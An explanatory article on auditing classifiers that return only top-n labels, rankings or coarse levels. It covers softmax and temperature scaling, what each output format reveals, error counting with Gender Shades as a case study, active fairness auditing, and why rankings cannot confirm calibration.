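# Auditing classifiers that return only top-n labels or rankings

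## What classifiers return and what an audit tries to measure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Photo apps use classifiers to tag pictures, hospitals use them to sort scans, and moderation teams use them to catch images that break the rules. An audit is a test of a classifier by someone other than its developer, such as a regulator, customer or outside researcher. The auditor wants to know how often the classifier is wrong, whether its stated probabilities match observed frequencies (calibration), how easily someone can cause an error by slightly altering an input, and how much its outputs reveal about its training data or parameters.

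Auditors often have to use the same interface as paying customers. They send an input and receive a reply, but can't see how the classifier produced it. Researchers call this black-box access, and an input together with its reply is a query. Whether queries alone can support a proper audit is disputed. Nearly every modern classifier computes a number for each class, but the reply usually contains much less, and many services return only a few class names or a single one. Several standard audit measures require the missing numbers.

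### From image to label

Take an image classifier with $K = 1{,}000$ classes, behind a service that returns five labels in order and no numbers. Inside, the computation runs like this:

1. A neural network turns the image into $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. Researchers call these raw scores logits. They can be negative, and they have no fixed scale.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into a probability vector, with one probability per class: $$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$
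3. Sorting the classes by probability gives the full ranking.
4. The class at the head of the ranking is the top-1 label, and its probability is the classifier's confidence.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains that classifiers use softmax because their output has to be a distribution over the classes, and the network's raw output is a list of arbitrary numbers. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, so even the full probability vector contains slightly less information than the scores.

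These values have the form of probabilities, but they may not be accurate. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), neural-network classifiers are widely reported to give probabilities that are generally overconfident. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. In the three-class example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51.

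Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking, because dividing a list of numbers by a positive constant cannot reorder it. The provider of the five-label service could therefore change the temperature and turn a badly overconfident classifier into a well-calibrated one, or the reverse, and an auditor would still get the same reply to every image.

### Five formats

A service can stop at any point in this computation and return what it has. Suppose the picture shows a beagle:

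| Format | Reply | What the auditor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability vector | 1,000 probabilities that sum to 1 | Only the common offset of the raw scores |
| Top-*n* scores (*n* = 5) | beagle 0.62, English foxhound 0.17, Walker hound 0.12, basset 0.04, bluetick 0.01 | Order and scores of the other 995 classes |
| Full ranking | beagle, English foxhound, Walker hound and so on down to the 1,000th label | Every number |
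| Top-*n* labels (*n* = 5) | beagle, English foxhound, Walker hound, basset, bluetick | Every number, and the order of the other 995 classes |
| Top-1 label | beagle | Every number, and every other class |

The table runs roughly from most to least informative, but neither the second nor the third row is strictly more informative than the other. Top-*n* scores show that the beagle leads by 0.45, which a ranking cannot show. If the scores are true probabilities, they also limit the missing scores, because the other 995 classes must share the remaining 0.04 and none can exceed 0.01. A full ranking gives no scores, but it orders all 1,000 classes. *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models* (2018) describes an audit that depends on this full ordering. The auditor collects the rank that a text model gives to each word of a known sentence, and one of the example ranks is 213. A top-5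 interface would not distinguish rank 213 from rank 6.

Pattern-recognition researchers have long sorted classifier outputs in a similar way. The textbook chapter *Combining Label Outputs* credits Xu and colleagues with three types: a single label, a ranked list of labels, and a numerical value for every class. It notes that any classifier can produce a single label, which gives no indication of certainty and no alternatives. *Document Image Processing* uses the same three levels and notes that a ranked list provides only the labels' relative positions. Top-*n* scores do not clearly fit this scheme. *SoK*, a 2023 survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues, divides interfaces into single labels, top-*n* scores and complete score vectors, and describes top-*n* scores as the closest match to most real prediction services. However, it has no category for an ordered list without scores, which is what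 the five-label service returns.

Commercial systems may not return a full probability distribution over classes. *The impact of abstract and object tags on image privacy classification* (2025) describes Clarifai, a tagging service that returns up to 200 tags from a dictionary of 6,568, each with a probability of being present in the image. The study assigns a probability of zero to every tag that Clarifai omits, which is convenient for building a feature vector. An auditor should not do this, because a missing score is unknown and may well be above zero. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for at most ten classes, that the number of classes varied between queries, and that the scores did not sum to one. It also reports that Google Photos showed ordered labels without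 scores.

Papers use the names of these formats inconsistently. In most, including *VICTOR* (2025), on auditing video classifiers, "label-only" means a top-1 label. Ilyas and colleagues use it for an ordered list of *k* labels, with the single label as the special case *k* = 1. "Top-*k*" means five labels without scores in *VICTOR*, but labels with scores in the survey by Suya and colleagues. A result for "label-only access" may therefore depend on getting five labels per reply when the auditor receives only one.

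### Order within an input, order across inputs

A ranking orders the classes for one image but does not order images by confidence. If two images are both labelled "beagle", the auditor cannot tell which label the classifier assigned with more confidence. A longer list does not help, because even a full ranking of 1,000 classes is compatible with any confidence in the top class from just above 0.001 (all classes nearly equal) to just below 1.

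The two kinds of order are easy to confuse because temperature scaling leaves the first alone, and it is tempting to assume that it leaves the second alone too. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a counterexample with three classes:

| Input | Scores | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
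| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Raising the temperature keeps the order of the classes the same for each input but reverses which input has the higher top-class confidence. The first input has two other classes moderately close to the top class. The higher temperature brings both closer, so their combined probability rises from 0.74 to 1.43 times that of the top class. The second input has one class almost level with the top class and another far behind. The close one has little left to gain, so the combined probability rises only from 0.95 to 1.34 times that of the top class. The second input therefore loses less confidence and overtakes the first. This reversal cannot occur with only two classes, because there is only one other class besides the top one.

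*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar toy case with four classes, in which the order of three images changes from A, B, C to B, A, C at a temperature of 0.3 and to A, C, B at 3.0. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) treats the effect as useful because better ordering across inputs allowed smaller sets of candidate labels in its experiments.

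It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but did little to the order of inputs, which supports their claim that swaps affect very few inputs in practice. Their theoretical argument, that swaps are vanishingly rare because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures, seems too quick. Once the curves have crossed, the order stays swapped until they cross again, so the example above still holds after small changes to its scores. The frequency hardly matters to an auditor who sees only labels, since that auditor can't see the order of inputs at any temperature.

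A hospital that wants a classifier to handle the easy scans and pass the doubtful ones to a doctor needs order across inputs. Rabanser and Papernot study this arrangement, in which the system answers when its confidence clears a threshold and otherwise abstains. The threshold works only if the classifier is more confident on inputs it is likely to get right than on those it is likely to get wrong.

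An auditor who knows how the scores order the inputs still doesn't know the probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), on checking the reasoning of language models, reports only measures that depend on this order. It does not report calibration, because any strictly increasing change to the scores would leave its results unchanged. An auditor whose interface returns only label rankings starts with neither the order of inputs nor calibration.

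Comparing the rank of one class across images does not reliably show where its probability is higher. A class in position $r$ has a probability of at most $1/r$, so the second-ranked class can have a probability as high as 0.5, while the first-ranked of 1,000 classes can have one as low as 0.001. For example, "beagle" may come second in one image with 0.45 and first in another with 0.20.

### How much one reply can carry

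Information theory puts a ceiling on each format. A reply that can take $R$ different forms carries at most $\log_2 R$ bits.

- A top-1 label is one of 1,000 possibilities: $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits.
- Five ordered labels can take $1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997 \times 996 \approx 9.9 \times 10^{14}$ forms, which is 49.8 bits.
- A full ranking can take $1000!$ forms, which is about 8,529 bits.

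Adding a 32-bit score to each of the five labels raises the maximum to about 210 bits. A full ranking can therefore carry about forty times as much information as top-5 labels with scores, but because it contains no scores, an auditor can't use it to check whether the classifier is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

Actual replies carry less information than the maximum, often far less. If the auditor sends only pictures of beagles to a good classifier, the answer "beagle" is nearly certain in advance, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

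None of this limits what many queries reveal. A thousand top-1 replies can carry up to 9,966 bits between them, more than one full ranking, and the auditor chooses the questions. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, consider an interface that keeps the probability hidden but reveals whether it reaches a threshold of the evaluator's choosing. One such reply is a single bit. Ask first about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and each further query halves the interval that contains the probability. Ten replies pin it down to within 0.001. (The work of Plaud and colleagues is mostly about avoiding this expense, with at most one query per example.)

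A deterministic classifier gives the same answer to a repeated query, so the auditor has to vary something between queries. If the service offers no threshold to adjust, that has to be the input. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) tries to recover a language model's withheld scores from one-token replies by changing the bias on chosen tokens between requests.

An audit therefore needs more queries when the classifier's output format is more restrictive. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which studies attacks on language models, reports that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks.

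### Two kinds of test

The tests in an audit fall into two groups, and reduced output affects them very differently.

Confidence-based tests use the classifier's scores. To check calibration, an auditor compares those scores with the share of predictions that are correct. To check an abstention rule, the auditor sorts the inputs by confidence and measures accuracy above each threshold. Without scores, the auditor can't do these calculations and must either find a substitute or leave the question unanswered.

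Attack-based tests search for inputs or records that expose a weakness. For example, the auditor might alter an image gradually until the label changes. The auditor can tell from the label alone whether the attack succeeded, so the test works even when the classifier returns only its top label, though the search may take many more queries. A longer list of labels helps because the auditor can see the target class move up, say from fifth place to second. Ilyas and colleagues build a coarse score from these changes in rank.

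A test can also lose only some of its power when a classifier returns less information. In *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022), a user marks some images and later checks whether a model trained on them. The basic check measures how far the mark shifts the model's probabilities. When the service returns only the top *n* labels, the check uses shifts in rank instead, and counts a class that has dropped off the list as rank *n* + 1. The check still detected the mark reliably, but it was much worse at telling the true mark for a class from a false one, because ranks carried too little signal. *VICTOR*, which tests whether a video classifier's developer used a protected dataset, lost even less. With five labels and no scores, it still found every case without a false alarm, and with a single label its detection rate fell slightly in some cases.

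The two groups also differ in what an auditor can conclude from a negative result. A calibration check on enough data gives an estimate whether or not it finds a problem. A failed search for adversarial examples shows only that this search found none with this number of queries, and a better search might still succeed.

### Why providers return less

Providers withhold scores partly to protect their models. Jagielski and colleagues point out that models are expensive to build, often more because of design work and data collection than the final training run, and that a customer might reconstruct one from its replies. A copy is valuable in itself, and an attacker can also study it to prepare adversarial examples for the original. Withholding scores can also help protect privacy, because membership inference, the attempt to decide whether a given record was in the training data, works better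 with accurate information about the model's confidence. Someone willing to pay for extra queries may still be able to recover that information.

Suya and colleagues add the more mundane motives that returning a few classes reduces network traffic and that ordinary users of a service with tens of thousands of labels would gain little from a score for each. The traffic argument is weak for the 1,000-class example. At four bytes per number, its whole probability vector takes up 4 kilobytes, usually much less than the uploaded picture. With 50,000 classes the vector would take up 200 kilobytes, which makes the argument somewhat stronger.

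Scores are also easy to misread. A customer who sees 0.9 will tend to read it as a 90% chance that the label is correct, which is unjustified if the network is overconfident or the service's scores do not sum to one. Hiding the scores prevents this mistake but also removes the most direct evidence an auditor could use to show that the scores were wrong.

Limiting a classifier's output seems to protect the model less than providers might hope. Several of the attacks that Jagielski and colleagues catalogue copy a model from labels alone, and *Data Isotopes* calls rank-only output "security by obscurity" that more advanced methods could likely overcome.

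## Recording what the interface returns and counting errors

An auditor first has to find out what the service returns, because the format determines which tests are possible. The auditor can answer some of the questions below from the documentation and most of the others by running a few hundred trial queries.

### A checklist for the interface

| Question | How to check | What the answer changes |
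|---|---|---|
| Does the order of the list mean anything? | Read the documentation. If there are scores, see whether they fall from top to bottom. | With an arbitrary order, the auditor can only count whether the right label is somewhere in the list. |
| Does the list vary in length? | Send clear, cluttered and blank images. | A varying length suggests a hidden score threshold, so a missing label may have scored too low rather than ranked too low. |
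| Do the scores sum to 1? | Add them up. | If they sum to more than 1, they are not probabilities of competing classes, and the top scores put no limit on the missing ones. |
| Does the provider publish the label set? | Look for a list, or a call that returns one. | Without it, the auditor can't tell a mistake from a class that the service doesn't have. |
| Do repeated queries agree? | Send the same inputs twice, some of them days apart. | If they disagree, the error rate is an average over possible replies. |
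| Which settings can a customer change? | Read the documentation and try them. | Every result holds only for the settings used. |
| Which model version replied? | Look for a version number in the reply. | Without one, a later audit can't separate a changed model from a changed test. |

A sum below 1 is weak evidence that the returned scores aren't probabilities, since a partial list of real probabilities also sums to less than 1. If a service drops every label that scores under 0.5, an empty reply still shows that no label reached 0.5, so the auditor should count empty replies separately from wrong ones.

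Suppose the auditor sends 300 images twice and every pair of replies agrees. If the true rate of disagreement were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so the rate is probably lower. A cache of earlier replies would produce the same agreement, so some repeats should come days later. If the replies vary, new images are a better use of queries than more repeats, provided the auditor has enough labeled images.

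Settings matter most when the classifier is a language model. It builds its reply from tokens (words or fragments of words), and many services let the customer set the temperature at which it picks them. Suppose a model that checks messages for spam gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 0 it always replies "yes", but at a temperature of 1 it picks at random using these probabilities and replies "no" 40% of the time. On spam messages with these probabilities, its accuracy is 100% at a temperature of 0 and about 60% at a temperature of 1.

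Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log-probability of −0.51 corresponds to a probability of 0.60. These probabilities are for tokens, not classes, so an auditor may have to add up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and other spellings. A bias setting adds a chosen number to a token's score before the softmax, so the auditor should record that number too.

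### What Google Cloud and Clarifai return

As of July 2026, Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, the reference page for replies from its Vision service, described two numbers returned with each label: a score from 0 to 1, and topicality, which measures how relevant the label is to the image. A tower may be equally certain to appear in a photo of the Eiffel Tower and a photo of a distant tall building, but the label "tower" is more relevant to the first. Google Cloud says it sorts detected objects by score but doesn't say this about labels, so an auditor should compare the order of the labels with both numbers.

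Google Cloud's label detection returns ten labels by default, according to its guide, and the customer can ask for a different number. The customer can also choose between a "stable" model, which is the default, and a "latest" one, according to Google's client reference. Neither name identifies a fixed version, so the auditor should record the date along with the model name.

SafeSearch, the part of the Vision service that moderators would use, rates an image in five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) on a five-level scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and returns no scores. Google Cloud says it uses levels to give customers "highly stable results across model upgrades". This format isn't in the earlier table. In one respect it is better than a full ranking of 1,000 classes, because an auditor can compare levels between images and see that one got a higher rating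 for violence than another. But a stable scale can hide a change of model, so an auditor who repeats the test after a year and gets the same levels can't conclude that the same model produced them.

Clarifai gives its customers more control. As of November 2025, according to *Prediction Parameters*, it returns 20 tags by default, and customers can ask for any number from 1 to 200 or set a minimum score. A separate call returns the complete list of tags. Customers can also request scores for specific tags. If this works for tags ranked below 200th, which the documentation doesn't rule out, an auditor could collect every score by requesting the tags in batches.

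An example on the same page shows why the auditor should check the sum. With the minimum score set at 0.95, a photo of a railway station gets 16 tags, from "train" at 0.9996 to "traffic" at 0.96. The scores sum to about 15.7 because Clarifai scores each tag separately. Top-1 accuracy makes little sense for such a service, since "train" scores only 0.0003 higher than "railway" and both are right. The auditor should test each tag separately instead. The auditor should also save the raw reply, because Clarifai's sample code rounds scores to two decimals, which leaves six of the 16 tags tied at 1.00.

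Clarifai updates its ready-made models regularly and uses the newest version unless the customer specifies another. The timestamps in its example show that a model version from March 2018 could still be called in December 2023. An auditor who specifies the version can repeat a test on the same model.

Other models on the platform return no list. In an example from Clarifai's *Legacy Inference via the API* (as of November 2025), a language model that accepts images replies to a photo with a paragraph about three seagulls in flight over water. Before counting errors, the auditor has to turn the paragraph into a label, and the rule for doing so affects the error rate. For example, the auditor has to decide whether "seagull" counts as correct when the true class is "herring gull".

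### Counting errors from labels

Several standard measures require only labels. Accuracy is the share of the $N$ test examples whose top-1 label is correct. Top-*n* accuracy is the share whose correct label is among the first $n$ returned, and an auditor with an ordered list of five can calculate it for every length from one to five. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each returned label, and shows which classes the classifier mixes up. With 1,000 classes it has a million cells, so even 50,000 test images leave most of it empty, and auditors usually merge classes or look only at the pairs that matter.

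If the classifier gets a share $p$ of the examples wrong, and the examples are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

To measure an error rate near 10% to within 2 percentage points, the auditor needs about 865 examples. Halving the margin to 1 point takes about 3,460. Comparing two groups takes more examples because both estimates add uncertainty. If both groups have error rates near 10%, measuring the difference to within 2 points takes about 1,730 examples from each. These sample sizes are the same whether or not the service returns scores.

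### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, needed only labels for its main result. It tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a face as male or female. Existing collections of test faces included too few women with darker skin to measure error rates for them precisely. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were women with darker skin, so an error rate of 35% would have a margin of about 20 points either way.

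Gender Shades introduced a benchmark built from the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The study chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The study then merged the types into two groups, lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI), so that small mistakes in reading a photo would matter less. It assigned gender from names, titles and appearance, using the same two categories as the services.

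The services made these errors in April and May 2017:

| Group | Share of benchmark | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The overall error rates show almost none of this, and they also depend on who is in the test set. If Microsoft's service kept the same four error rates on a test set with IJB-A's composition, its overall error would fall from 6.3% to about 2.2%.

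The gaps are much too large to be due to chance. IBM's 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women is based on about 271 women, so it has a margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points. Some of the smaller error rates are less certain. Microsoft's 0% is based on about 385 men, and a true error rate of up to roughly 0.8% could produce no errors in a group of that size.

The European photos tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, which could have affected the error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge this, so they looked separately at South Africa, whose photos were comparable in resolution to the European ones and whose parliament has both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. This is good evidence against photo quality as the explanation,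 although the comparison group is small. Face++ made no errors on lighter-skinned South African women, of whom there were only about 27. Buolamwini and Gebru are also cautious about the cause, since skin tone may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

The published percentages are enough to rebuild an approximate confusion matrix for Microsoft:

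| | Labelled female | Labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Women (566) | 505 | 61 |
| Men (704) | 18 | 686 |

Based on the matrix, the paper appears to have swapped the true positive rate and the positive predictive value. The true positive rate for women is the share of women whom the service labels female, here 505 of 566, or 89%. The positive predictive value is the share of people labelled female who are women, 505 of 523, or 97%. The paper gives 89.3% as the positive predictive value and 96.5% as the true positive rate. Its error rates by group are still right, because they are the share of each group that the service got wrong, but anyone reusing its true and false positive rates should recalculate them.

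Only IBM returned a confidence score with its label. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, the group on which IBM's classifier was least accurate. A customer could therefore have used low scores to send doubtful cases to a person. The scores were probably still too high for darker-skinned women, since the classifier labeled only 65% of them correctly. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, so an auditor could not compare their confidence across groups or with their accuracy.

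### What a fixed threshold hides

A two-class service turns its score into a label by comparing it with a threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru object that the companies had picked the threshold and that customers could not adjust it to choose their own balance between false positives and false negatives. Labels alone give an auditor a single point on the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. An auditor needs scores to plot the whole curve.

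To see how much this can hide, take two classifiers that look for harmful images and flag anything with a score of 0.5 or more. Both score the same ten images, in the same order:

| | Five harmful images | Five harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Classifier B | 0.95, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.10 |

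Both classifiers miss the fifth harmful image and wrongly flag the first harmless one, so each has an error rate of 20%. Their labels match on every image, so no measure based on the labels for these images can tell them apart.

Now suppose the provider raises the threshold to 0.7 because of complaints about false alarms. Classifier A still catches four of the five harmful images and no longer flags any harmless ones, so it makes one error. Classifier B catches only one harmful image and still flags a harmless one, so it makes five errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 also gives one error for A and five for B.

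The two classifiers differ even more when the system can abstain. If it refers every image that scores from 0.4 to 0.6 to a person, classifier A refers two images and gets the other eight right. Classifier B refers six and gets two of the remaining four wrong. Its error rate on the images it decides itself rises from 20% to 50%, because its mistakes are among its most confident decisions. An auditor who certified both classifiers based on their labels would have certified them only at the threshold of 0.5, and the report should state that limit.

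The missing information is sometimes partly available. SafeSearch's five levels allow four cut-offs, which is enough for a rough ROC curve and a crude abstention rule. If the classifier is a language model choosing between two one-token labels at temperature 0, a bias setting can work as an adjustable threshold. Adding $b$ to the score for "harmful" is equivalent to moving the threshold from 0.5 to $1/(1+e^b)$, so a bias of 2.2 lowers it to about 0.1.

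### Choosing queries to compare groups

In *Gender Shades* the test set was fixed in advance. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask whether an auditor could manage with fewer queries by choosing each one in light of the earlier replies. They study demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often they get a positive decision such as a loan:

$$\mu = \Pr(\text{positive} \mid \text{group 1}) - \Pr(\text{positive} \mid \text{group 0})$$

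The auditor can calculate the difference in approval rates between groups from the model's decisions alone, without knowing the correct ones. With random sampling, the number of queries needed to estimate this difference to within $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. When approval rates are near 50%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 770 queries per group.

The active method needs an extra assumption, which is that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses. The auditor also has to know how people's characteristics are distributed in the two groups. It then works like this:

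1. Consider every model of that type that agrees with all the replies so far.
2. Find the largest and smallest group difference among these models.
3. If they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, stop and report the midpoint, which must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.
4. Otherwise, send the query that leaves the least work to do even if the reply is the less helpful one, and go back to step 1.

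If a lender approves everyone above some income and its records contain 1,000 possible incomes, an auditor can find the cut-off with about ten queries by halving the range each time. The auditor can then calculate each group's approval rate without further queries.

The saving shrinks as the model gets more complicated. For linear classifiers with $d$ features, and groups whose features follow normal distributions, Yan and Zhang show that the minimum number of queries is around $d$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for more general types of model, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of that type can label in every possible combination. Once $d$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$, there are cases in which no choice of queries does much better than random sampling. For a margin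 of 2 percentage points, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 2,500, and a large image network has a VC dimension far above that. The bound concerns the worst case, so active queries could still help with a particular network, but an auditor of image classifiers can't count on it. The method looks much more promising for a credit model with a dozen features.

Active queries can also limit what the company can change after the audit. Suppose one group has 800 people, the model type is flexible enough to label them in any combination, and the auditor checks a random 400. The estimate will probably be accurate at the time of the audit. But the company could then change its decisions for the other 400 without contradicting any reply it gave, moving the group difference by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if every model that agrees with the recorded replies has a group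 difference within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate. The four-step method has this property because it doesn't stop until all the remaining models nearly agree.

The guarantee can require many more queries. In one of their examples, a fixed number of random queries is enough for an accurate estimate, but the number needed for a manipulation-proof one grows in proportion to the size of the group. Choosing the best query at step 4 is also computationally intractable in general, so they designed a practical randomized version. They tested it on logistic regression models trained on two datasets, one on criminal reoffending and one on student performance, using 20 to 120 queries. At every query count, it left the company less room to change the group difference than either random sampling or a standard active-learning method did. One of the two active methods usually estimated the difference more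 accurately than random sampling, but neither was consistently better than the other.

The guarantee holds only if the company keeps using the same type of model and doesn't change the answers it gave, and it doesn't help against a provider that answers auditors differently from customers. It also covers only the rate of positive decisions. Comparing error rates between groups, as *Gender Shades* did, also requires the true label of each example, and Yan and Zhang leave open how to design efficient queries for such measures.

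## Checking calibration from rankings and top-n lists

An auditor can count errors from labels alone but needs the classifier's probabilities to check calibration. An auditor who sees only labels or rankings can't show that the classifier is well calibrated, though the labels are sometimes enough to show that it is badly calibrated.

### Three measures

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts the $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

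$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{N_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. If the predictions in a bin have an average confidence of 0.85 and 75% of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.10.

The Brier score compares the whole probability vector with the truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_{ij} - y_{ij})^2$$

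Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the classifier gives class $j$ on example $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Papers on two-class problems often count only one of the two classes, which halves the score.

Log loss uses only the probability of the true label:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_{i,\text{true}}$$

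It is 0 if the classifier always gives the true label a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit.

Of the three, only ECE measures calibration alone. Plaud and colleagues explain that scores like the other two have a calibration part and a refinement part, and that the refinement part reflects how well the classifier separates the examples. If 10% of images are harmful, a classifier that gives every image a 0.10 chance of being harmful is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling harmful images from harmless ones. It has an ECE of 0 but a poor log loss.

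ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose half of the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 89% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 81% of the time. Both confidences are off by 0.08, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so its gap is 0. Small bins can make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. If it makes 20 predictions at 0.80, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07.

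"Calibrated" can also mean several things, which need different amounts of output:

| Kind of calibration | What the auditor compares | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Confidence and accuracy over all predictions | Top score |
| Top-label | Confidence and accuracy, separately for each returned label | Top score |
| Class-wise | Each class's probability and how often that class is the true one | All $K$ scores |
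| Full | The whole probability vector and the frequencies of all classes among inputs that get that vector | All $K$ scores |

*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives a separate correction procedure for each of the first three. A classifier can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it always states a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 70% of the images it labels "beagle" and 90% of those it labels "basset". If it returns the two labels equally often, its ECE is 0, but its stated confidence is off by 0.10 on each label.

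### Why a ranking cannot confirm calibration

Suppose two services label images as harmful or harmless. Both give any particular image the same label, and 80% of the labels are right. Internally, one service's confidence is always 0.80 and the other's is always 0.99.

| | Always 0.80 | Always 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.93 |

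The two services could be the same network at different temperatures. Dividing the first one's scores by 0.30 before the softmax raises its confidence from 0.80 to 0.99 without changing any label.

With more classes, a full ranking doesn't help either. If 80% of the top-1 labels are right, the ECE could be anywhere from 0 to almost 1. With 1,000 classes, an ECE close to 1 would require confidence near 1 whenever the classifier is wrong and near 0.001 whenever it is right. The rankings can't rule this out, although no sensible classifier behaves that way.

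Changing the temperature can greatly affect calibration in real networks too. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, chose the temperature with the lowest log loss on labeled examples that the network had not trained on. For ResNet-110, an image network, this cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it cut ECE from 5.5% to 1.9%. An auditor who received only rankings would have seen no change in either case.

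A provider that fits the temperature on too few examples could also make an overconfident classifier more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is a single best temperature if the network gets at least one of the examples wrong. If it gets them all right, as it may on a small set, lowering the temperature always improves the log loss, so the fit pushes every confidence toward 1.

Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Guo and colleagues also tested LeNet, a small network design from 1998, which was less accurate than ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 but had an ECE of only 4.9% before any correction.

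Some other corrections, such as matrix scaling, can change the top-1 label. Matrix scaling replaces each score with a weighted sum of all $K$ scores plus a constant. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never changes the top-1 label. If an auditor repeats a test on a deterministic service and some labels have changed, the provider must have done more than adjust the temperature.

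### What a ranking can refute

Because the label at rank $r$ has a probability of at most $1/r$, an example whose true label is at rank $r$ has a log loss of at least $\ln r$ and a Brier score of at least $1 - 1/r$. The Brier score equals this minimum when the top $r$ labels each have probability $1/r$.

Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets*, give an example with ten classes in which the true label comes first 60% of the time, second 26% of the time, and so on. For 1,000 images and a service that returns five labels, their percentages give:

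| Rank of the true label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Not in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 600 | 260 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Images at this rank or better | 600 | 860 | 920 | 960 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Lowest possible log loss | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| Lowest possible Brier score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

An unlisted label is at rank 6 or below, so the auditor counts it as rank 6. Averaged over the 1,000 images, the log loss is at least 0.37 and the Brier score at least 0.23. The margin of error on the log loss figure is about 0.03, so if the provider advertises a log loss of 0.30 on images like these, the claim is wrong. A well-calibrated classifier can have a high log loss if it is often unsure, so this doesn't prove that the classifier is badly calibrated.

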